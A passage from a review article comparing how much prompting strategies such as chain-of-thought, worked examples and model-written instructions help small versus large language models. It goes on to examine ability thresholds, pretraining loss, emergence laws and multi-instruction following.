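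Different starting scores cannot explain this contrast, but 8% of 50 puzzles is only four, so GPT-5-mini's decline could be chance. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models either. Neither of the other two models benefited, though one is weak and the other strong. Llama 3.1 8B solved nothing with any prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the rules alone and none with examples.

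### Instructions written by a stronger model

Some strategies raise small models' scores by more points than large models' scores. In *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) had a model write the instructions for a task. The model is given three example questions without answers, writes a plan for solving each, and merges the plans into a single instruction. The same model or a different one then receives that instruction with every new question.

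They tested this on BBH-Induct, a set of 23 reasoning and language tasks, using 25 questions per task. The comparison prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so these gains are on top of any from CoT:

| Llama 3.1 model | Comparison prompt (%) | Gain, instructions by GPT-4o | Share of errors removed | Gain, instructions by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 62.0 | +7.88 | 21% | +3.30 |
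| 70B | 82.1 | +5.33 | 30% | +6.90 |
| 405B | 85.0 | +3.95 | 26% | +3.48 |

With GPT-4o's instructions, the smallest model gains twice as many points as the largest. Chen and colleagues conclude that smaller models depend more on explicit guidance. But the larger models have a larger share of their errors removed, so the pattern reverses when gains are measured in points and not when they are measured as a share of errors. The reversal is also uncertain. The 8B model's gain exceeds the 405B model's by 3.9 points, and with about 575 questions per score, the standard error of that difference could be as large as 3.4 points. The real error is smaller because each prompt was tested on the same questions.

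The last column shows that the gain depends on which model writes the instructions. The 8B model loses more than half of its gain when it writes its own instead of using GPT-4o's, while the 405B model does almost as well. Gemini 1.5 models, which also wrote their own instructions, gained more at larger sizes: 1.9 points for Flash 8B, 3.1 for Flash and 4.5 for Pro. Small models seem better at using good instructions than at writing them, so a user can have a strong model write the instructions once and reuse them with a small model.

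Some of the 8B model's gain probably comes from learning what the task is. BBH-Induct replaces each task's original instructions with a short phrase, such as "Similar Movie Recommendation" above a list of film titles. When asked which of two sentences was sarcastic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32% with the comparison prompt, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its own instructions raised this to 64%. On MMLU-Pro, where the questions are clear without instructions, each model's own instructions added 0.3 points for the 8B model and 1.1 for Llama 3.3 70B.

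The order reverses again on a harder task, where the two larger models gained far more than the smallest. Chen and colleagues also had the models decode words with every letter shifted by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With self-written instructions, the 8B model went from 0.8% to 2.6%, the 70B model from 30.4% to 50.2%, and the 405B model from 44.2% to 61.4%. The method could do little for the 8B model, which could hardly decode any words to begin with.

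### Argument Generation

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, reported a similar advantage for small models. Their method, Argument Generation, has the model write arguments for and against each possible answer and then pick the answer with the strongest case. They tested nine models on nine datasets covering commonsense questions, logic, truthfulness and social bias. Compared with a plain zero-shot prompt, the method added 4.66 points on average for models under 7 billion parameters, 4.94 for those of 7 to 8 billion, and 0.45 for the largest. They noted that this contradicts the earlier finding that larger models gain more from prompting.

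The averages hide two problems. The largest group contains only two models, Llama 3 70B and Aya 35B. By the published scores, Llama 3 70B gained 4.3 points and Aya lost about 3.4, so the figure of 0.45 describes neither. And nearly all of the small models' advantage comes from DiFair, a test of gender bias. On that test, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.0% with the plain prompt and 55.4% with Argument Generation. Such a low starting score may mean that the plain prompt failed to get usable answers. Leaving out DiFair changes the averages as follows:

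| Models | Gain on all nine datasets | Gain without DiFair |
|---|---|---|
| Three models under 7B | +4.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.0 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +4.3 | +4.7 |

Without DiFair, the method slightly hurts the smallest models, and within the Llama 3 family the larger model gains more. The published scores may also contain an error. On one dataset, where models rate the quality of arguments, Llama 3 70B and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 have identical scores to two decimal places with all four prompts. *Let's Argue Both Sides* is therefore weak evidence that small models gain more, although it shows that a prompt can greatly improve a small model's score when that score starts very low.

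### Worked examples now help mainly the weakest models

In the 2022 experiments, worked examples with written steps helped very large models and often harmed small ones. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion, on GSM8K's word problems and MATH's high school competition problems. All their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some also included worked examples.

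Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring on GSM8K, most of the stronger models did as well or better without examples. The standard scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, but the prompt told models to put the answer in a box. Models without examples often followed that instruction, and the program misread their answers. The examples had seemed to help because models copied their format, which the program could read.

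In the corrected scores, examples still clearly helped some weak models: Llama 3.2 1B and two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and the original Qwen. They did not help Qwen2.5 1.5B or Llama 3.2 3B, so whether examples help depends on a model's generation as well as its size. Cheng and colleagues also replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX". In most cases this barely changed the scores of the 7-, 14- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, which suggests that these models made little use of the examples' content.

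This result does not directly contradict the 2022 tables, because the baselines differ. Cheng and colleagues asked for steps in both prompts, so they measured only the added effect of the examples.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included a baseline without any such request. The study tested three models of similar size on GSM8K: Mathstral 7B, which Mistral AI trained for mathematical reasoning, and the general-purpose models Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the highest score from prompts with 1 to 16 worked examples from the dataset.

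| Model | Problem alone (%) | With "Let's think step by step" (%) | With worked examples, best result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 (+2.3) | 74.2 (−9.6) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 (+2.3) | 87.6 (−1.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 (+14.1) | 80.3 (+13.0) |

Mathstral solves 84% of the problems without worked examples, so poor reasoning doesn't explain why adding them lowers its score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues argue that the examples distract it by imposing an unfamiliar style and format. In another experiment that supports this, they replaced the dataset's examples with solutions Mathstral had written itself, and its score rose to as much as 83.6%, about the same as with no examples. A lower score with worked examples can therefore mean that a model is too weak to copy the steps, or that it already has a better way of writing them.

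The scoring method also affects the results here. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.0% when a program searched for the dataset's answer format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. Someone who used only the first method would have concluded that one example leaves the model almost unable to do arithmetic.

### From the prompt into the weights

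A CoT prompt adds a cue to the input that makes a model more likely to write out steps. Since 2022, developers have trained models on many worked solutions, which changes the weights so that a model is likely to start with a step even without the cue. They also train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, which makes the models more likely to use the kinds of steps that led to those answers.

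Pushkin and colleagues quote two answers that show the difference. They asked how much water is left in a mixture of two fruit drinks after some of one has spilled. Mathstral calculated the water in each drink, added the amounts and reached the correct answer, 15 liters. Llama 3.1 8B began with "16 liters" and only then started to calculate. It reached 15 partway through but then confirmed its original wrong answer. Asking Llama to think step by step can help by making it calculate before it answers, but Mathstral does this anyway. This probably explains much of why Llama gained 14.1 points and Mathstral only 2.3, although the models are nearly the same size.

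It also shows how much small models have improved. Given only the question, Mathstral and Qwen2.5 7B both score above 80% on GSM8K, while PaLM 540B reached 56.9% in 2022, even with CoT.

The same change appears in commercial models, whose sizes are mostly unpublished. The Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 science questions from GPQA, asking each one 25 times with each prompt.

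| Model | Type | Change in average score with "Think step by step" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not a reasoning model | +13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Not a reasoning model | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not a reasoning model | +4.4 (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning model | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning model | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning model | −3.3 |

These are the largest and smallest gains among the five models without built-in reasoning, and the results for all three reasoning models. Even the larger gains overstate what most users would get, because Meincke and colleagues told the models in the comparison condition to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking". When they left out that instruction, many of the models wrote out some reasoning without being asked. CoT also made reasoning models 20% to 80% slower.

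A model can become less reliable without its average score showing it. Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times. On this measure, CoT raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 10.1 points but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2. They concluded that CoT can help with hard questions but cause occasional errors on easy ones.

If training makes models of every size write out steps, the gain from CoT prompting should approach zero at every size, and this size effect should disappear. Large models may still benefit more than small ones from the reasoning itself. Testing that would require comparing models of several sizes from one family, each with built-in reasoning on and off. These studies measured how much the prompt adds, but none made the comparison needed to show how much built-in reasoning adds at each size.

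### Rules and word limits

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested a prompt that restricts how a model reasons. The prompt, called Sculpting, tells the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, not outside common sense. On 100 GSM8K problems, it raised GPT-4o-mini from 86% to 93% and GPT-4o from 88% to 97%, but left GPT-5 at 97%. Khan called this the "Prompting Inversion" and argued that rules that prevent mistakes in weaker models hinder stronger ones.

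The samples are too small to show that pattern. Khan ran each problem once with each prompt, and Sculpting beat ordinary CoT by only two problems on GPT-4o-mini and four on GPT-4o. GPT-5 had only three errors left to fix. It was the only model Khan tested on the full set of 1,317 problems, where it scored 96.4% with CoT and 94.0% with both Sculpting and the plain prompt. This is good evidence that CoT works better than Sculpting for GPT-5, but it doesn't show that Sculpting helps weaker models.

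Khan's examples do show how rules can cause mistakes. One problem describes a phone as "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. With CoT, GPT-5 took this to mean two years old, as intended. With Sculpting, it took the phrase literally, added two years to one and got the wrong final answer.

Word limits seem to favor large models. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which models of up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than the large ones. He then gave seven models those 115 problems with a strict length limit, such as 50 words for mathematics. The four large models, of 32 to 405 billion parameters, improved from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three small ones fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim concluded that large models often make errors because their answers are too long.

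The choice of problems undermines this result. Hakim selected the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them and small models well. Some of that was luck, so almost any change of prompt would tend to raise the large models' scores and lower the small ones'. A fairer test would apply the word limit to all 1,485 problems. The most striking claim, that brevity puts large models ahead on mathematics and science, rests on 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from a science exam.

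### What decides which model gains more?

The table below pairs a smaller model with a larger one from each study that compared them. Scores and gains are in percentage points, except for the maqamat, which are scored on the 1-to-5 scale. Where sizes are unpublished, the smaller model is the one its developer presents as smaller or less capable.

| Study and task | Strategy | Smaller: starting score, gain | Larger: starting score, gain |
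|---|---|---|---|
| Ghoshal and colleagues, HumanEval, base models | CoT | 1.5B: 9.8, +13.4 | 14B: 15.9, +28.7 |
| Ghoshal and colleagues, HumanEval, instruction-tuned models | CoT | 1.5B: 64.6, −15.2 | 14B: 84.1, +2.4 |
| Morsy and Zirikly, maqamat | Classical excerpts | Qwen3 8B: 1.51, −0.50 | GPT-4o: 2.33, +0.54 |
| Schepanowski and Ling, 50 puzzles | Examples of a search procedure | GPT-5-mini: 8, a loss | GPT-5-Thinking: about 8, +22 |
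| Chen and colleagues, BBH-Induct | Instructions by GPT-4o | 8B: 62.0, +7.9 | 405B: 85.0, +4.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, BBH-Induct | Self-written instructions | 8B: 62.0, +3.3 | 405B: 85.0, +3.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, shifted letters | Self-written instructions | 8B: 0.8, +1.8 | 405B: 44.2, +17.3 |
| Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, nine datasets | Argument Generation | Under 7B: 48.2, +4.7 | 35B and 70B: 63.5, +0.5 |
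| Khan, 100 word problems | Rules | GPT-4o-mini: 86, +7 | GPT-5: 97, 0 |
| Hakim, 115 selected problems | Word limit | Three models up to 3B: 84.4, −3.1 | Four models, 32B to 405B: 40.2, +26.3 |

Which model gains more seems to depend on the kind of strategy. In the first four rows, the model has to produce its own steps or imitate an example, and the larger model gains more each time. The smaller model does best when a stronger model has already written the plan. The two BBH-Induct rows are the most direct comparison, because only the source of the instructions changes. GPT-4o's instructions raise the 8B model's score by 4.6 points more than its own instructions do, but raise the 405B model's by only 0.5 points more. Argument Generation is an exception, because small models gain more from it even though it requires a lot of extra work from them. However, that advantage depends on a single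 dataset.

The smaller model's starting score explains some of the results. A model that can hardly do the task gains little, as in the shifted-letter task. But GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-Thinking respond differently despite starting at about the same score, as do the small instruction-tuned Qwen and DeepSeek code models.

In two of the three rows where the smaller model gains clearly more, the larger model's high starting score limited its gain. With GPT-4o's instructions, the 405B model gains fewer points than the 8B model but removes a larger share of its errors. In Khan's 100-problem sample, GPT-5 could have gained at most 3 points. In the third row, Argument Generation, the difference comes from DiFair and from Aya's losses. The two largest models started at only 63.5% on average, so a high starting score doesn't explain that result.

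Training can matter as much as size. "Let's think step by step" adds 14.1 points to Llama 3.1 8B's score and 2.3 to Qwen2.5 7B's, though the two models are almost the same size. That 11.8-point difference is larger than the difference between the small and large models in four of the table's rows. Testing a prompt on a small model is therefore more informative than knowing the model's parameter count.

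## Is there a level of ability below which a prompt cannot help?

A prompt can supply facts, examples or a plan, but the model has to carry out each step with the skills it already has. Larger models may therefore gain more because a model needs some minimum ability before a prompt can help it, and beyond that point the same prompt can help a great deal. The evidence supports such thresholds on some tasks, but they depend on how well a model has been trained as well as on its size, and they are less sharp than test scores make them look.

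### Why a chain needs reliable steps

Suppose a problem takes n steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If a single wrong step spoils the answer, CoT prompting produces a right answer with probability pⁿ. If the model answers correctly without CoT with probability d, the prompting gain is

G = pⁿ − d,

which is positive only when p is greater than d^(1/n). With five steps and d = 5%, the break-even value of p is about 0.55.

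| Chance of getting each step right (p) | Score with CoT (%) | Gain over a direct score of 5% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.6 | 8 | +3 |
| 0.7 | 17 | +12 |
| 0.8 | 33 | +28 |
| 0.9 | 59 | +54 |

The value of p increases by the same amount from each row to the next, but the gain rises by 5 points between the first two rows and by 26 between the last two. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a threshold in the final score.

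The break-even point also depends on the task. With the same direct score of 5%, it is 0.22 for two-step problems and 0.74 for ten-step problems. If the model already answers 40% of five-step problems correctly without CoT, p has to exceed 0.83 before CoT helps.

The PaLM models' 2022 scores on GSM8K are consistent with this account. If every problem took five steps, the scores would imply these values:

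| Model | Score with CoT (%) | Implied p | Break-even p | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.1 | 0.53 | 0.55 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 29.9 | 0.79 | 0.63 | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | +39.0 |

On this reading, PaLM 8B got each step right about half the time, just below the rate at which CoT would have helped. The table illustrates the model but does not test it, since any score can be converted into some value of p.

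*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to calculate how many steps a model can chain before its success rate falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, that is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Two models that look almost equally good on single steps can therefore differ greatly on long problems.

### What the simple model leaves out

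*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the same law formally, under the explicit assumption that errors are independent. Real errors are not independent, so pⁿ can be too low or too high.

The formula's prediction is too low when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 80% of steps right on the easier half of a test and 20% on the harder half. Its average is 50%, so the formula predicts a score of 3%. But the model would solve 33% of the easier problems and almost none of the harder ones, or 16% overall. So a weak model can gain from CoT on easy problems even if its average p is below the break-even point.

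Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a large error in this direction in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave 19 models chains of up to 20 software tasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. The pass rate on 20-task chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the pass rates on the separate tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from how they built the chains, because few later tasks depended on earlier ones and a model could often skip some.

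In other experiments, models did worse than the formula predicts. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other. A model that solves 90% of each set should solve 81% of the pairs. Most models scored below the product of their scores on the two sets, and in four model families the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times the more expensive one's. Some models overlooked details in the first problem because a second one followed it. Others solved the first but then made mistakes on the second that they did not make when it stood alone. p seems to fall as the problem gets longer, especially for small models, so they need more ability before a chain helps.

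Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching step 15 without an error. A model that stayed 99% accurate at every step would have had an 86% chance. Planting wrong sums in the earlier turns reduced accuracy on later turns further, even in larger models. Reasoning models did not show this effect.

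*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar departure from the pⁿ formula on repetitive tasks. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short sequences and then collapsed around a certain length, faster than it would with a constant error rate.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts from a mathematical model that the best chain length shrinks as a language model becomes larger and more capable. A larger model would then need fewer steps as well as being more reliable at each one. If the probability of getting each step right rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the success rate on an eight-step chain rises from 6% to 17%. If the better model needs only five steps, its success rate is 33%.

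### When the plan is missing

The formula also assumes that the model knows which steps to take. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested this by having a stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a plan for each problem that named the intermediate results to find but did not give their values. They gave the plans to Qwen3-8B, with its built-in reasoning switched off, for 38 AIME problems that it had failed in an earlier test, and allowed it eight attempts at each.

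| Addition to the problem | Problems solved at least once, of 38 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| General advice to break the problem into parts | 5 |
| A plan for a different problem | 5 |
| The right plan | 17 |
| The right plan with the intermediate answers | 15 |

The right plan helped much more than general advice, and adding the intermediate answers did not help further. On these problems, the 8-billion-parameter model seems to have been held back more by not knowing what to do than by carrying out the steps unreliably. A specific prompt can supply the knowledge that a generic CoT prompt leaves out. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 8B gains more from instructions written by GPT-4o than from its own. Testing with only one generic prompt can therefore overestimate the level of ability a model needs before a prompt can help.

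Some failures remain even with the plan. Wang and colleagues also tested six models, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, on 354 problems. Depending on the model, 33% to 48% of the problems were ones where the model solved every tested step at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given the plan and all the intermediate answers. Removing likely grading errors lowers the range to 24% to 37%. The failure is less common on other problems, because the researchers chose these ones for showing this pattern in a Qwen base model. They also did not separately test the final step, which joins the intermediate results. Joining them seems to be a skill that a model of any of these sizes can lack.

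### Pretraining loss as the scale

If there is a threshold, we need a scale of ability to locate it, and parameter count is a poor one. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues plotted scores mainly against training compute and parameter count, but warned that no single measure captures every aspect of scale. Pretraining loss is a better measure because it reflects both model size and the amount of training. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%.

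In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They trained three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. Du and colleagues tested GSM8K only with few-shot CoT prompts, so the GSM8K curves show the loss at which CoT starts to produce right answers, but not how much it adds to a plain prompt.

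The same team trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. All of them scored near chance on the four harder tests. A 6-billion-parameter model thus fell above or below the threshold depending on how much text it was trained on.

Du and colleagues also show how a loss threshold turns into a size threshold. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N as

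L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that an extremely large model would approach, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to data. If an ability appears at loss η, the smallest model that has it has

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. In an invented example, let α be 1/3, η be 2.2 and L∞ be 1.8. If longer training lowers L∞ to 1.7, the difference η − L∞ grows from 0.4 to 0.5, and the required size falls to (0.4/0.5)³, or 51% of what it was. A small improvement in training can therefore halve the size at which a prompt starts to work.

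The model size needed for a given level of ability has fallen quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's scores, divided by the number the model actually has. Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-2.4B, for example, matched or beat Mistral 7B four months after Mistral's release with about a third of the parameters. That rate cannot last, because over four years it would shrink a 100-billion-parameter model to about 4 million parameters. But the trend helps explain why thresholds have moved to smaller sizes.

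Not every skill comes to fit in smaller models in this way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how well 100 open models with known release dates recalled facts, many of them obscure. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and about a tenth of what the density trend predicts. Li argues that training can pack reasoning into fewer parameters, but that each unrelated fact takes up its own space. If one step of a chain requires recalling an obscure fact, a newer small model may fail at that step as often as an older one, unless the prompt supplies the fact.

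Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. Du and colleagues note that losses are not directly comparable between models that were trained on different text or that split text into tokens differently. They add that instruction tuning can raise scores on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, so a threshold for base models may not hold for their instruction-tuned versions.

### Fine-tuning moves the threshold

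Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether a model that scores at chance when prompted shows signs of the ability after fine-tuning. They tested intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a series of open base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, with few-shot prompts and again after fine-tuning on each of four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical.

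With few-shot prompts, the scores followed a hinge-shaped curve:

Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope, and E is the loss at the point of emergence. Checkpoints with a loss above E score B, and below E the score rises linearly as the loss falls. As in the experiments by Du and colleagues, checkpoints of different sizes had similar scores at the same loss.

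Fine-tuned checkpoints followed the same kind of curve, but it bent at a higher loss, so weaker models rose above chance. More fine-tuning examples moved the bend further. For D examples, Snell and colleagues describe it by

E(D) = k × log(D)^a + C,

with constants k, a and C fitted to the results. They call this an emergence law. Setting D to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt gives a prediction of where the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

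They fitted the law using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which all scored at or near chance when prompted, and checked it against the two larger models. The predicted loss at emergence was within 0.07 of the true value on all four tasks. They then left out the most trained checkpoints to see how early a prediction could succeed. The table compares the training compute of the first model above chance with that of the strongest model used for the prediction.

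| Task | How far ahead the prediction worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The method is fragile near these limits. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out just the last checkpoint increased the error from 0.003 to 0.985, which makes the prediction useless. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored at most 0.16%. They predicted emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against. The prediction applies only to models trained on the same data as Llama 2.

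An additional experiment on MMLU bears most directly on whether a prompt can help a model below the threshold. Snell and colleagues compared several ways of moving the point of emergence:

- Using five worked examples instead of none had no meaningful effect on it.
- Prefix tuning, which trains a short sequence of numbers that acts as an extra piece of prompt, improved models already past the threshold but did not help weaker ones past it.
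- LoRA moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at rank 1.

On this test, prompts helped only models already above the threshold, while a very small change to the weights helped models below it. But the result covers only one multiple-choice exam and base models from 2023. Snell and colleagues did not try different wordings or specific plans, and they note that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might have had more effect.

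They also say they do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may reveal an ability the model already has, or speed up the learning of one that further pretraining would have produced. The LoRA result favors the first explanation, because at rank 1, LoRA trains only about 0.05% as many numbers as a large weight matrix holds, which leaves little room for new knowledge. The effect of extra examples fits the second explanation better, though a model may also need many examples to learn how to use what it knows. If fine-tuning mostly reveals abilities, a model that scores at chance when prompted may still have the ability, but if fine-tuning mostly teaches them, the prompted score was a more accurate measure of what the model could do.

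### Are thresholds produced by the scoring?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in ability usually come from the way researchers score answers. For example, a model that answers 3,117 + 2,365 with 5,472 instead of 5,482 has three of the four digits right, but exact-match scoring gives it zero. If each digit is right with probability p, the chance of a perfect four-digit answer is about p⁴, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even if p improves smoothly.

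Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped at the largest sizes, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell smoothly as the models grew. With more test questions, even the smaller models' accuracy was above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. The LaMDA models' apparent jumps on several multiple-choice tasks also disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used a continuous score.

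The size of a test can hide progress in the same way. A model with p = 0.2 on five-step problems would solve 0.03% of them, less than one of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K. At p = 0.3, a 50% improvement on single steps, it would still solve only about three.

This objection uses the same formula, pⁿ, as the threshold explanation, but applies it to digits instead of steps. The two accounts therefore agree that smooth progress can produce a sudden rise in accuracy, and disagree mainly about whether to call that rise a threshold. A model that gets most steps right but the answer wrong is of little use to someone who needs the whole answer to be right, and CoT still does harm below the break-even point. Partial credit is more useful for judging how close a model is to that point.

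On some tests, however, the jump remains under continuous scoring. Snell and colleagues scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. Du and colleagues found the same on MMLU and C-Eval. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. This score improved before the loss reached the threshold, but a model can improve its score without knowing any answers. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75, and one that starts out confident and wrong can improve towards 0.75 just by becoming less confident. The models did better than 0.75 only after the loss fell below the threshold. Smooth improvement on a continuous score therefore doesn't always show that an ability is growing.

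Later work mostly takes a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training, which a single badly chosen score could not produce. The measures describe features of the models' text, such as vocabulary, so the results show that abrupt changes occur but not that these changes affect prompting.

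### Models of the same size on both sides

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that chance can decide whether a model acquires an ability. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting values, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck.

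There was also a true minimum, since models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide the layer was. But this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a model can succeed even if it is smaller than the size at which performance typically jumps.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. Eighty times, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with new random values, then continued its training on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some of the resulting models scored near 0% on MMLU because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. Every version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the same mix scored around chance or better. The split in the smaller model also appeared in a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

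Much of the ability that emerged in this experiment was answering in the right format, since guessing alone scores 25%. The jump on MMLU in other studies may partly have the same cause, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this. Their method also repeats only part of a language model's training, because 80 full pretraining runs would cost too much. If luck affects full pretraining in the same way, a small model's failure to benefit from a prompt is weak evidence about other models of its size. The 2022 comparison of PaLM 8B with PaLM 62B, for example, used one model of each size.

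## Can small models follow long instructions and use what is in the prompt?

To benefit from rules or worked examples in a prompt, a model has to understand them, keep track of them while writing, and apply them. A model that fails at this can gain nothing from the prompt, even if it has every skill the task needs. If small models are worse at this, elaborate prompts will help them less.

### Several instructions at once

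IFEval, a widely used test of instruction-following, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) extended it with 216 writing tasks, each given with one to ten compatible instructions. The first three columns of scores show how often an answer obeyed every instruction, and the last shows how many of the ten instructions it obeyed on average.

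| Model | All obeyed, 1 instruction (%) | All obeyed, 5 (%) | All obeyed, 10 (%) | Average share obeyed, 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 8 | 0 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 37 | 4 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 32 | 2 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95 | 40 | 2 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 96 | 63 | 19 | 87 |

Within the Gemma family, larger models follow multiple instructions much better than smaller ones. But Qwen2.5 72B does only slightly better than Gemma 2 9B with five instructions and no better with ten, so parameter count is a poor guide to how well models from different families will do.

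The formula for chains of reasoning steps, pⁿ, also estimates how often a model follows all n instructions in a prompt, provided p is measured with all n present. This matters because models follow each instruction less reliably as others are added. Gemma 2 9B follows a single instruction 91% of the time, which would give 39% for ten, but the actual figure is 4%. With ten instructions present, its rate for each one falls to 74%, and 0.74¹⁰ is 5%. Across six models, Harada and colleagues found that multiplying the rates for single instructions gave estimates that were off from the true ten-instruction score by 34 points on average, compared with 2 points when they multiplied the rates measured with all ten present.

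Small models therefore have two disadvantages. They start with a lower p, and it often falls further. The drop is 25 points for Gemma 2 2B, 17 for Gemma 2 9B and 9 for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5 72B is again an exception, with a drop of 20.

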